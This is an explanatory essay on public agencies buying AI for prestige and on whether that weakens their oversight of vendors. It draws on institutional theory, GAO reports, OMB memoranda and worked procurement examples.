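# Prestige-Driven AI Adoption by Public Agencies and the Resulting Oversight Gap

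## Why public agencies seek legitimacy, and what it takes to oversee an AI vendor

Public agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies for work ranging from translating letters to comparing faces at airports. They make many of these purchases to solve a problem they have defined, and others mainly to gain legitimacy, the judgement of voters, funders, peers or politicians that an organisation is proper and up to date. Prestige-driven adoption means buying or announcing AI mainly for that legitimacy, with no defined need to test the system against. An agency that buys this way still has to supervise, audit and challenge the vendor, and people who study government disagree about whether the reason for buying makes that harder.

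A city housing department might choose a vendor and announce that an AI assistant will soon answer tenants' questions about rent and repairs. If nobody has written down which questions the assistant must answer, how often it may be wrong, or what the department owes a tenant who acts on a wrong answer, the department will have no standard to judge it by. When the vendor reports 40,000 conversations six months later, the department would not be able to tell whether the assistant is working well.

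The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes a milder, real case in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies and software for much of the federal government, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. This was a vendor-driven acquisition, in which the supplier introduces AI that the agency had no specific requirement for. Whether or not GSA wanted the chatbot for show, it lacked a written purpose to measure the tool against, as the housing department did.

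### Legitimacy and the pressure to look alike

A shop that serves people badly loses customers and closes, but tenants of a city housing department mostly cannot go elsewhere. The department's budget depends instead on whether the council believes it is well run. It therefore has a reason to show the outward signs of good management, even as those signs change from year to year.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field resemble one another so closely. Their answer was institutional isomorphism, the tendency of such organisations to grow alike under outside pressure, whether or not the shared practice works. One of the cases behind the idea was WNET, New York's public television station. Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* that the station was short of money after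 federal budget cuts. Consultants proposed a more top-down structure to "make the sleepy nonprofit seem modern", and WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

DiMaggio and Powell traced isomorphism to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure. Coercive pressure comes from rules and dependence on funders. The White House's AI Action Plan promotes adoption inside federal agencies, and Congress has appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government, so an agency that wants a share of the money needs an AI project.

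Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy a respected peer when nobody knows what works, because copying feels safe. For *Making Sense of AI Benefits*, Madan and Ashok (2025) interviewed 38 people in and around Canadian public administration. One described senior officials who read about AI in *Forbes* and conclude that "we've got to do that too". Others described chief information officers competing to adopt the latest technology first.

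Normative pressure comes from shared professional standards, which people pick up in training, at conferences and from colleagues in other agencies. GSA runs a government-wide AI community of practice whose monthly meetings cover federal guidance and the products companies offer. An official who attends for a year learns what the profession expects a competent colleague to do about AI.

None of these pressures inherently favours buying a system over checking it. Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, count procurement rules and data-protection law among the coercive pressures on agencies, and public accountability and auditability among the professional norms. If every agency in a field audited its vendors, a newcomer would be under pressure to do the same. The theory is also well known but hard to test. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017),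 in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, concluded that researchers had measured similarity in so many ways that, after three decades, the strength of the evidence was difficult to judge. They cite a study which found that British public organisations largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice.

Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does, or between what it does and the result its work should produce. The housing department decouples if it pays for the assistant while its staff still answer every call themselves. It also decouples if the assistant talks to thousands of tenants but repairs take as long as before. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who in 1977 expected decoupled organisations to keep inspectors at a distance. The gap is hard to see from outside. *Government AI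 Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) judges that procurement disclosures and official statements reveal formal adoption better than day-to-day use. It looked instead for traces of AI-assisted writing in ten government-related sources and found statistically significant signs in four of them by 2026, up from a baseline near zero in 2021.

### The three phases of a purchase

US federal purchases go through pre-award, award and post-award phases, and most public buyers follow roughly the same order. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, listed the checks for each phase of an AI purchase in memorandum M-25-22.

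Before award, the agency defines its requirements, plans the purchase and writes the solicitation that vendors answer. OMB wants a team that mixes technical, legal, privacy and purchasing staff, and solicitations that encourage vendors to offer portable data and models, clear licences and open prices. The most important check at this stage is a specific statement of what the product must do. The housing department, for example, might require the assistant to answer nineteen in twenty repair questions correctly, in the four languages that most tenants speak, and to pass the rest to a person. The agency needs a stated requirement like this to run an acceptance test, which a product must pass before the agency pays for it or uses it.

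At the award stage, the agency compares offers, negotiates and picks a vendor. OMB requires contract terms on the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and vendor lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that makes leaving more costly than accepting worse terms. It encourages but does not require agencies to test a system before they sign. If an agency runs an independent test, OMB wants the data to resemble real conditions as closely as possible and to be hidden from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its product to the test. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, because the vendor still has competitors. Afterwards, it must negotiate any missing right with the one company that can grant it.

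After an agency awards a contract, it deploys the system and monitors it until the contract ends. Most of the system's working life falls in this phase, long after the announcement. OMB expects an appropriate official to authorise the system before it goes live, and the agency to oversee it in line with the contract. If the agency decides not to renew, it has to enforce the terms on data and rights that it secured at the start.

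### Oversight capacity and the oversight gap

Oversight capacity is the staff, access, contract rights and willingness that an agency needs to supervise, audit and challenge a vendor. Supervising means knowing what the system does day to day, auditing means testing it independently, and challenging means withholding payment, demanding changes or leaving the vendor. These tasks require different people and powers, so an agency can be good at one and unable to do another.

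| Task | Staff | Access | Contract rights | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise | A named official who knows the work that the system does | Logs, error rates, complaints, notice of model updates | A duty on the vendor to report changes and failures | Managers who ask for figures that may embarrass them |
| Audit | Data scientists and engineers from outside the project team | The live system, and test data that the vendor has not seen | A right to test after award as well as before it | Readiness to put a failure in writing |
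| Challenge | Contracting officers and lawyers, with technical advice | Audit results, and the agency's own data in a usable form | Payment that depends on performance, a right to corrections, exit terms | Leaders who will admit in public that a purchase went wrong |

An agency needs a list of its AI systems before it can supervise them, and it may not have one. The Small Business Administration must report an inventory of its AI uses every year, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that it had not done so consistently.

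An agency may be unable to audit a vendor's system because its contract lacks a single clause. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they had bought a planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, and that the terms gave them no way to require testing after award. An agency's ability to challenge a vendor depends on how well it has defined its requirements. The Defense Department first funded Maven, its system for finding potential targets in satellite and aerial images, without well-defined requirements, and officials found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

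Staff are the scarcest item in the table. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) argues for staff who can procure and test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to change or retire it, and for funding that lasts beyond the launch of a strategy. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed reported limited access to such experts. Willingness is the hardest item to observe, because an agency can employ the testers, hold the rights and still never use them. It is also the item that the motive for a purchase would affect most directly, because an agency that values a system for the impression it makes loses some of that benefit if the system tests badly.

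The oversight gap is the difference between the checking that an agency's AI systems require and the checking it can do. A small office with a chatbot that gives opening hours may have almost no capacity to check AI and almost no gap, while a well-staffed ministry that uses AI to rank benefit claims may have a large one. The gap can also grow even when staff do their jobs as well as before. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, so unless the number of people able to check those systems rose at a similar rate, each system received less attention.

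### Why AI needs more checking than ordinary software

Commercial AI developers update their models continually, and agencies often buy AI as an ongoing service, so the model that passed an acceptance test in March may not be the one that answers tenants in September. A payroll program, by contrast, gives the same output for the same input until someone installs a new version. GSA staff who run USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' chatbots, run the same tests on the leading models over time. They told GAO that they could not otherwise judge whether a new version was worth its often much higher price.

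An AI model can become less reliable over time even if nobody changes it. This is called model drift, and it usually happens because conditions no longer match the data the model was trained on. For example, the city may change its rent rules, making last year's correct answers wrong, or new tenants may ask questions that earlier tenants never asked. Unlike ordinary software, which often fails with a crash or an error message, a drifting assistant keeps answering in the same confident tone, so the department learns of the problem only if someone checks its answers against the rules.

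Vendors tend to keep their training data, instructions and internal test results confidential. Makers of ordinary software guard their code too, but a buyer can usually read a specification of what the program does with each input. No complete specification of that kind exists for a modern AI model. Endacott and Leonardi argue in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism* that machine learning draws on so much data that no single client could grasp its scope, and that many organisations may not realise what criteria the system applies. They add that a vendor's model tends towards whatever suits the average user across all its clients. An agency whose public differs from that average has to find out for itself how well the model serves them, without a ready-made standard for what counts as good enough. Officials at the National Institute of Standards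 and Technology, the US body for measurement and technical standards, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.

### Mixed motives and three views of the gap

Few agencies buy AI for a single reason. The trade news site PYMNTS, summarising a report on federal adoption, lists efficiency, service delivery, national competitiveness and national security as aims of both the Biden and the Trump administrations. Besides conducting interviews for the Canadian study, Madan and Ashok surveyed public servants and consultants in spring 2022 and analysed 272 responses to see which pressures were associated with a belief that AI brings benefits. Only citizens' demand for better service had a significant effect, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. The coefficients for imitation (0.07), professional norms (0.06) and political mandates (0.02) were not distinguishable from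 zero. Consultants increased all of these pressures but had no significant direct effect on the belief itself.

That is limited evidence against the idea that officials simply follow fashion. The survey predates ChatGPT, and it measured what respondents thought AI was good for, not why their agency signed a contract. The whole model explained about 19 percent of the variation in those beliefs. Madan and Ashok also classify citizens' demand as a coercive pressure, reasoning that agencies must meet expectations to remain relevant and legitimate. An agency that adds a chatbot because residents expect one is both meeting a need and protecting its legitimacy.

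There are three rival views on how a prestige motive, where present, affects oversight. The first is that adopting AI for show weakens oversight, because an agency that bought a system for its appearance has little reason to look closely at how it performs. The second, more hopeful view is that any adoption builds oversight, because officials learn to question vendors and test systems by working with them. The third is that motive matters little, and that powerful vendors and thin staffing create the oversight gap whether an agency bought for need or for show.

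## The view that adopting AI for show weakens oversight

The argument that adoption for show weakens oversight is older than government AI. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations that adopt a structure for legitimacy tend to shield it from inspection and rely on good faith instead. Later writers explained how organisations come to measure the wrong things, copy the look of capable institutions, and accept tasks before they can carry them out. People who hold this view of AI procurement combine these ideas to describe how an agency moves, step by step, from an announcement to dependence on the vendor.

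### Why an organisation avoids inspecting itself

Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written procedures) from the work its people do each day. They thought that many formal structures spread because society has come to regard certain professions, programmes and techniques as the proper way to do things, while most theorists of the time assumed that formal structures spread because they coordinate work well. Meyer and Rowan's examples of such techniques already included data processing. An organisation that uses an accepted technique looks modern and responsible, and critics find it harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the technique improves the work.

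Appearances matter more where outsiders cannot easily judge an organisation's output. A customer can inspect a car and a court can condemn it, but it is much harder to show that a particular high school graduate is defective. Meyer and Rowan put government bureaucracies close to schools in this respect. They also thought that an organisation could make its output easier or harder to judge. In their account, American schools went from giving specific training that outsiders judged strictly to offering loosely defined services that outsiders judge by certificates. A housing department likewise becomes harder to judge when it stops promising repairs within ten days and starts promising "a modern service".

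Meyer and Rowan considered four ways an organisation might respond when a structure it has adopted does not suit its work, and found a fault in each. An organisation that refuses to follow the fashion loses support, and one that cuts itself off from outsiders soon disappoints them. Leaders who admit that the structure does not work damage the organisation's legitimacy, and those who promise reform concede that the present structure is defective. Most organisations instead decouple the structure from the work and avoid looking closely at the gap between them. Meyer and Rowan wrote that close inspection of such an organisation "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency".

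Instead of inspecting work, people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, overlook anomalies and avoid questions that would make somebody lose face. Organizations make their goals vaguer and drop figures on results. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure. Accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and other government agencies also accept credentials at face value, because this is more stable and certain than inspecting.

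Meyer and Rowan were writing about how organisations treat their own work. Applying their argument to an AI vendor assumes that an agency extends the same good faith to its supplier. One reason to think it does is that testing the vendor's product also tests the agency's decision to buy it. But an agency can blame a vendor in a way that it cannot blame itself, and a leader in difficulty might welcome a test that shows the vendor is at fault. Supporters of the view can answer that blaming the vendor becomes useful only after the public has noticed a failure, and that until then both the agency and the vendor gain from silence.

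The 1977 paper is theoretical, with illustrations from schools, hospitals and firms. It proposes experiments, such as giving managers descriptions of different environments and seeing how much monitoring they propose, but reports no results from them. It also leaves open whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, because people who act in good faith often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. For example, a housing clerk might quietly correct the assistant's wrong answers every morning. This helps tenants but leaves no record that the department could use against the vendor.

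### Checking that misses the point

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that researchers had paid too much attention to one kind of decoupling, the gap between policy and practice. They considered another kind, the gap between means and ends, more common and more consequential. An agency has a policy–practice gap if its rules require a test of every AI system and nobody runs the tests. It has a means–ends gap if staff complete the impact assessment and update the inventory as required but still do not know whether tenants get correct answers.

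Bromley and Powell linked the means–ends gap to three consequences. As organisations try to monitor work whose effect on their goals is unclear, their internal structures grow more complex, they reform themselves constantly, and they often divert resources from their core goals. An agency with an AI board, an AI inventory team and a new AI strategy every year would fit this description, and the officials on its board may be the same people who could have tested the systems.

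An agency that buys AI for appearance may well produce more monitoring documents than its neighbours, because the documents also look modern and responsible. The expected weakness in its oversight is a lack of checks that could embarrass it.

In *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, Peters (2026) reviewed 24 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that many current governance practices are symbolic. Eight of the studies mentioned technical or ethical standards as a way to govern AI, four mentioned ethics boards, two mentioned impact assessments and two mentioned audits. Another eight named no concrete mechanism. These counts are only indirect support because they describe what researchers have written about, and an agency could audit its vendors without any study mentioning it.

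### Isomorphic mimicry

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) examines why decades of effort to strengthen governments in poorer countries had achieved so little. Part of the explanation it gives is isomorphic mimicry, or copying the outward form of a capable institution without its ability to do the work. The term "mimicry" comes from biology, where, for example, predators avoid the harmless scarlet kingsnake because it has the same coloured bands as the venomous coral snake.

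Mozambique's system for managing public money scored higher than that of every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a framework that aid donors use. The country earned a B for its written laws and procedures but a C for what officials did in practice. Its budget documents were exemplary, but information on how ministries spent the money was poor. Officials said the new systems required management skills they did not have.

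Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock explain the pattern by whether funders and superiors judge a change by its results or by its fit with the current agenda. Officials commonly satisfy an agenda by defining the lack of a particular solution as the problem. For example, a government might adopt a medium-term spending plan because its budgets swing from year to year and leave roads half built. If officials start to describe the problem as "we have no medium-term plan", adopting the plan counts as solving it, even if the roads remain unfinished.

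When a department adopts AI for prestige, the problem it sets out to solve is that it has no AI. Signing the contract solves that problem, and nothing an AI assistant later tells a tenant can change that. Managers also cannot reward the staff who run the assistant for good performance that nobody has defined, so they judge them by whether they followed procedure.

The three authors add that organisations can benefit from ignorance. Every organisation needs signals of both success and failure, but one competing for legitimacy has reason to limit evidence that could reveal failure. They give the example of a costly courthouse that donors helped to build in the Solomon Islands after a civil conflict. It was well built and photogenic, with a low carbon footprint, but it stood mostly unused. Two blocks away, a police station had a backlog of hundreds of cases, most of which did not need a courthouse.

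They stress that mimicry occurs everywhere, including among start-ups that want to impress investors. But they expect it to be most harmful where public bodies face no competitors, where others judge them by conformity, and where international donors promote standard solutions. Public agencies in rich countries also lack competitors, but the effect is probably weaker there because they tend to face stronger auditors, courts and newspapers, which make a hollow reform harder to sustain.

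### Too much load, too early

*Building State Capability* also warns against premature load bearing, which means giving an institution tasks before it is strong enough to perform them. Builders can cross a chasm by shooting a thread across and using it to pull over a string, then a rope, then a steel cable. If they send heavy goods over on the string, they lose both the goods and the string. An office with two capable testers can likewise lose its ability to test if it suddenly has to oversee a dozen complex systems. The testers may start signing forms without testing properly, and new staff will learn to do the same.

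Pritchett (2019), in *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing*, gives evidence for this from construction permits. The World Bank recorded how long a permit should take under each country's laws, and separately asked firms how long theirs had taken. In Sudan, the law implied 270 days in 2014. Of 108 firms that had obtained a permit, 101 had waited less than 15 days, and the median wait was five days.

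Pritchett and three co-authors compared such figures across countries and took very quick permits as a sign that a firm had got around the rules. Among the countries with the weakest administrations, quick permits were more common where legal procedures were longer. When the analysis treated countries with above-average requirements separately, the increase in quick permits was 10 percentage points for the lowest-capability countries. Stricter law appeared to reduce compliance in every country that scored below 4 out of 10 for capability.

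The figures are associations, and weak governments may write strict laws because they have little intention of enforcing them. Permits are also very different from AI contracts. But Pritchett's explanation of why the situation persists applies fairly well to both. Firms find it easier to arrange their own exception than to campaign for better rules, the reformers who won a strict law do not want it relaxed, and politicians benefit from discretion. In AI procurement, vendors might prefer an unenforced testing rule to an enforced one, the advocates who fought for the rule would not want it weakened, and leaders could still decide which projects face a real test.

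### From the announcement to dependence

Applied to a single purchase, these ideas give the following chain.

1. The agency has not defined a need, so it cannot write an acceptance test.
2. Without a test, the agency has no evidence to challenge the vendor with. A contracting officer who wants to withhold payment has to show that the product falls short of something the vendor promised. Tenants' complaints show that some answers were wrong, but the vendor can reply that the contract does not say how many may be.
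3. The new system joins the list that the same few experts must check, and every system on the list gets less of their time.
4. The leaders have tied their reputations to the launch, as those of the Los Angeles school district did with a much-publicised chatbot. An official who finds a fault has to report it to the people who presented the system to the public, so the report may arrive late, in softer words or not at all.
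5. Dependence grows in the meantime. Staff arrange their work around the system, colleagues who remember the old procedure leave, and vendor lock-in sets in. A bad test result would now present the leaders with a problem that they cannot easily solve, which gives them another reason not to ask for the test.

Much of this can happen when an agency is not seeking prestige. A deadline, for example, led the Federal Emergency Management Agency to buy the planning tool that it could not test after awarding the contract. Useful systems also take up experts' time, and any long contract creates some dependence.

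The motive for adopting AI matters most where leaders' reputations are involved. If a director buys a system to shorten a backlog, her credit depends on whether the backlog shrinks, so she will want to check. If she buys it to look modern, she gets most of the credit when she announces it and has little to gain from testing it later.

Concern for appearances could also encourage early, quiet testing, because a public failure is far more embarrassing than a private one. Whether a leader tests depends on how likely she thinks a fault is to come out. AI systems seldom fail visibly, and if her agency never recorded how well its staff answered questions, it has nothing to compare the system with, so she may reasonably expect never to be found out. The same concern for reputation could lead to more testing where journalists, courts or opposition politicians follow the project closely.

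### What extra systems do to checking time

The table illustrates the effect on scarce experts, using only invented figures. The example agency's qualified staff can do 1,200 hours of checking a year.

| Case | Hours of checking needed | Hours of checking done | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve systems at 300 hours each | 3,600 | 1,200 | One third |
| Four more systems bought for show, also at 300 hours | 4,800 | 1,200 | One quarter |
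| Four more systems bought for show, at only 30 hours | 3,720 | 1,200 | About 32 percent |
| Sixteen systems at 300 hours, and leaders discourage half the checking | 4,800 | 600 | One eighth |

When the agency adds four demanding systems, its oversight gap grows by half, from 2,400 unmet hours to 3,600. To meet a third of the need again, the agency would have to find another 400 qualified hours, a one-third increase that matches the growth in the number of systems.

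If the staff divide their time equally, each system gets 75 hours a year, down from 100. They probably would not, and could instead check four systems fully and ignore the other twelve. If they choose the four showpieces because reporters ask about those, the original twelve systems get no checking. If leaders exempt the showpieces, the original twelve keep their 100 hours each and the new ones get none. The average is 75 hours in every case, so it does not show which systems are neglected, and that matters a great deal if one of them ranks benefit claims.

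The damage depends on what the agency buys. In the third case, four simple chatbots that give opening hours hardly change the share. An agency that buys AI for show may well choose something simple and visible, and it would then lose little checking time.

The second case would look the same if the agency had bought the four extra systems for good reasons. It supports the view only if the desire for prestige leads agencies to buy systems they otherwise wouldn't, and if the number of experts does not rise to match. The fourth case isolates the effect of motive, because it has as many systems and qualified staff as the second and differs only in the agency's willingness to use those staff.

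### Evidence from municipalities and companies

Supporters of this view expect an agency that adopts AI for show to gain approval without becoming better able to do its work. In a 2026 study of 30 officials from 25 German municipalities, researchers called this pattern "legitimacy–capacity decoupling". At least 20 of the municipalities had only one participant, so no colleague could confirm or contradict that person's account. The sample is also too small to compare municipalities that had similar staff but different reasons for buying AI. The study can help describe the pattern, but it cannot establish how common the pattern is or whether the wish for legitimacy causes it.

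For *Making Digital Transformation Discussable*, Patalon (2026) worked with municipal staff in six focus groups to develop a guide for discussing digital change. Using the guide, participants identified coercive, mimetic and normative pressures in their own offices. This support is limited because Patalon built the guide around those concepts, so participants were looking for them. The study suggests that officials recognise such pressures once they have words for them, but it was not designed to measure how the pressures affect vendor supervision.

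Research on companies complicates this view. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations using 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

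An agency may fail to test an AI system by accident, so an untested system is poor evidence that the agency bought it for show. The technology office may assume that the programme office is checking the answers, while the programme office assumes that the technology office is. Clearly assigning the duty to check could close such a gap, but it would do little in an agency whose leaders prefer not to know whether the system works.

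### What this view predicts

Only this view predicts that, among agencies with equal staff and similar vendors, those that bought AI for appearance should check it less than those that bought it for other reasons. If staffing and vendor power explain the whole oversight gap, the two groups should check about equally. If experience matters most, agencies that have used AI for longer should check more, whatever their reasons for buying it. An oversight gap alone does not favour any of the three views, because people who blame vendor power and thin staffing also expect agencies to check AI badly, and people who think adoption builds oversight expect new adopters to do so at first.

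The result of such a comparison would depend on what the researcher counts as checking. Counting completed assessments and board meetings could make the agencies that bought AI for show look the most diligent, for the reasons Bromley and Powell gave. Better measures would be tests on data the vendor had not seen, failures staff reported in writing, payments the agency withheld and contracts it ended. The time between an employee first noticing a fault and a senior leader acting on it would also be informative, since this view implies that bad news about a showpiece travels slowly.

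Equal staffing is the hardest condition to meet. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue that organisations with more tasks than they can perform are tempted to retreat behind a façade. If that is right, limited capacity leads to buying for show as well as resulting from it, and agencies that bought for show will tend to have had fewer experts to begin with. A researcher who ignored this would blame the motive for oversight gaps that the staff shortage had caused.

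Comparing a system that an agency's leaders publicise with one that they do not would reduce the problem, because the same experts and contracting office are responsible for both. However, publicity may bring outside scrutiny to the publicised system, which would mix the effect of publicity with that of the motive. Research on Compstat, which police departments use to manage by crime figures, comes close to the comparison between organisations, though it does not concern AI.

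## The view that adopting AI builds the capacity to oversee it

People who favour rapid adoption can grant that an agency bought its first AI system to look modern and still expect its oversight to improve. They think officials learn to judge AI mainly by using it, so the reason for the first purchase matters less than what staff do afterwards. A housing department that announced an assistant without defining its purpose has started badly, but its clerks will find out which questions the assistant gets wrong, and its lawyers will notice which clause the contract lacks. They can put a test and that clause into the next contract. A department that bought nothing may make the same mistakes later, perhaps with a more important system.

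### Why experience helps a buyer judge

The theory that best supports this view comes from research on companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows, and that companies often acquire it as a by-product of doing their own research or running their own factories.

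Part of the argument rests on how individuals learn. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom it was their first language. An official who has managed one AI contract likewise brings some concepts to the next. She may know that an assistant can answer 95 percent of all questions correctly and still give wrong answers to most tenants who write in Somali, so she asks for accuracy figures by language.

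Cohen and Levinthal thought that a company that fails to invest early in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which they called lockout. It knows too little to notice developments that should change its mind, and learning costs more later because it has less to build on. A company needs some absorptive capacity even to judge the value of acquiring more. Public agencies could face the same problem. A director who has never worked with AI cannot easily tell whether a vendor's demonstration is remarkable or routine, and has little basis for deciding whether testers are worth their salaries.

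The theory also implies that brief exposure does little good. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who suggested that learners who stop practising one kind of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next. A three-month pilot that ends with a press release might therefore teach an agency almost nothing. Nor can a company simply buy the capacity from consultants, because much of what matters is knowledge of its own routines, which newcomers need considerable time to learn. If consultants run the housing department's pilot, the department may end up with a working assistant but no employees who know why it works.

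A capable in-house expert is not enough if colleagues lack the background to understand what the expert tells them, so it matters how agencies organise AI work. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, cites research showing that some public bodies put this work in separate data teams while others integrate it more closely, with different barriers in each case. A separate team may learn quickly but pass on little of what it learns to the programme office that writes the next contract.

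Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on American companies' research spending. If absorptive capacity matters, companies should have more reason to spend on research where outside knowledge is harder to learn, and the results broadly agreed. This is evidence that companies value learning, but it doesn't show that experienced buyers catch more faults in what suppliers sell them. A clerk who uses a vendor's assistant also sees only its answers, and so can't see why it fails the way an engineer at the company that built it can. In most agencies the nearest thing to research is testing: writing questions with known answers, marking the system's output and comparing rival models. The theory therefore supports this view more strongly for agencies that test what they buy than for agencies that only use it.

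Knowledge of one AI product may go out of date within months, but some of it lasts. If the housing department keeps 500 real tenant questions with their correct answers, it can use them to test any vendor's next model. Experience carries over less well between different tasks. Cohen and Levinthal warned that learning by doing makes a company better at what it already does without preparing it for something new, so running a chatbot that gives opening hours may be poor training for supervising a system that ranks benefit claims.

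### How a façade can become real

Skill in testing is of little use to an agency that would rather not find faults. Supporters of the hopeful view therefore need a reason to think that an agency that adopted AI for show will come to take it seriously. They can find one in research on recoupling, in which an organisation brings its daily work into line with a policy it had adopted only formally.

Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted formal budgeting rules for appearance while officials went on dividing the money as before. To make the rules look credible, the agency hired people with the right training, who tended to believe in the rules. As these newcomers grew in number and influence, the agency's practice moved towards the rules.

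Something similar could happen with AI. A department that wants its announcement to be convincing has to staff its new AI office. If it hires engineers who care whether tenants get correct answers, they will press for tests. This depends on the newcomers staying and gaining authority, though, and a department that lets the vendor's employees run the project brings in nobody who could change it from within. Tilcsik's study also covers only one agency, so it shows that something adopted for show can become real, but not how often.

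*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes an urban elementary school in the United States where a new principal made teachers follow accountability policies that had previously had little effect on their classrooms. This upset the routines they relied on, and they called the result "turmoil". *Inhabited Institutionalism* (Cleckner and Hallett, 2022) explains that tighter links between policy and practice can bring uncertainty and conflict, and can threaten an organisation's legitimacy if its members think the new practices are ineffective or insincere.

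An official who began to enforce a neglected testing rule halfway through a showcase project would probably meet similar resistance from the vendor, the project team and the clerks. Leaders who bought the system to look good might stop her just to restore calm. The school illustrates another difficulty for this view, since a policy may do little for pupils even when staff finally obey it. This is Bromley and Powell's means–ends gap.

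### How a public promise can bind an organisation

Announcements may themselves create pressure for better oversight. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) considered companies that make claims about social responsibility they do not yet live up to. They argued that this gap between talk and action, which most writers treated as a fault, can also stimulate improvement, even if the company never fully achieves what it described.

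*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) sets out the process in more detail, using other researchers' case studies. One examined banks that adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for social and environmental risk in large projects. Organisations that state their ideals publicly expose themselves to pressure from activists, journalists, regulators and their own employees, and the researchers found a "creeping commitment" to what the banks had said. In another study, companies in the Irish food industry became uneasy about their public claims, and the fear of failing gave them a motive to work harder to meet them.

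If a housing director promises accurate answers in four languages, the tenants' association can hold her to it. The promise does not bind the vendor, but it gives her a reason to seek a contract that does. This works only if the promise is specific and someone outside the agency cares whether she keeps it. Christensen and colleagues note that many organisations are deliberately vague so they can deny having promised anything in particular. A director who promised only "a smarter service for tenants" could claim success whatever happened.

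As ambitious claims multiply, audiences can also stop expecting any of them to matter, which Christensen and colleagues call "aspirational inflation." If every department in a city announces an AI project in the same year, each promise probably attracts less scrutiny. *Talk-action Dynamics* is mainly a theoretical paper, and its examples are companies that critics could observe at least in part. Tenants and reporters can catch wrong answers, but they rarely see whether a department tests its vendor's system.

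### The policy argument for starting early

The United States and Britain have both made rapid adoption a policy. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI, along with M-25-22 on purchasing it. In M-25-21, which replaced instructions from the Biden administration, OMB told agencies to remove barriers to adoption, publish an AI strategy and appoint a chief AI officer. OMB also gave them until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

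Under the memorandum, an agency can exempt a pilot from these safeguards if the pilot is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it, though OMB still wants the agency to apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to experiment with AI, as supporters of this view would like, but it also relaxes the duty to test at the stage when an agency has the most to learn from testing.

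In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration identified slow adoption in large organisations, more than a shortage of models, as the obstacle to benefiting from AI. It proposed giving leading language models and training to every government employee whose work could benefit, and setting up a scheme to lend AI specialists quickly between agencies. The lending scheme is closest to what Cohen and Levinthal describe, as long as the specialists work alongside permanent staff who keep what they learn.

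Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the British government, which published it in January 2025 and undertook to carry out all fifty recommendations. His approach to public services, "scan, pilot, scale", was to watch the market for useful tools, try promising ones quickly, and spread those that worked across government. He wanted departments to get small sums easily for pilots, face more controls as spending grew, and share results so that others could learn from them. This staged approach fits the learning argument better than giving everyone access at once, because a department sees results before it commits large sums.

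Both plans are motivated mainly by hopes for higher productivity and better services. Any improvement in oversight would be a by-product, and counting the employees who have a chatbot would not show whether any of them had learned to question a vendor.

Supporters can reply that delaying adoption can also weaken oversight. Staff without an approved tool may paste tenants' details into a consumer chatbot that the agency does not know about and so cannot supervise. An agency that waits until AI is unavoidable may also have to learn to oversee AI on a system that ranks benefit claims instead of one that translates letters.

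In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, describes a worker at California's unemployment agency who still considered himself the new guy after seventeen years, because mastering the accumulated rules took even longer. When claims surged during the pandemic, the agency could not simply train more people. Pahlka also argues that rules become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy, so sensible advice from the top reaches front-line staff as a strict checklist. An agency that treats AI guidance as a checklist could use up its testers' time proving compliance.

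Pahlka's concern is close to Bromley and Powell's point that monitoring can draw effort away from an organisation's goals. But an agency that no longer has to fill in the forms might do less checking of every kind, including acceptance tests, which are also procedures. Her argument supports removing paperwork that doesn't help anyone judge whether a system works, but not dropping a test that uses real tenants' questions.

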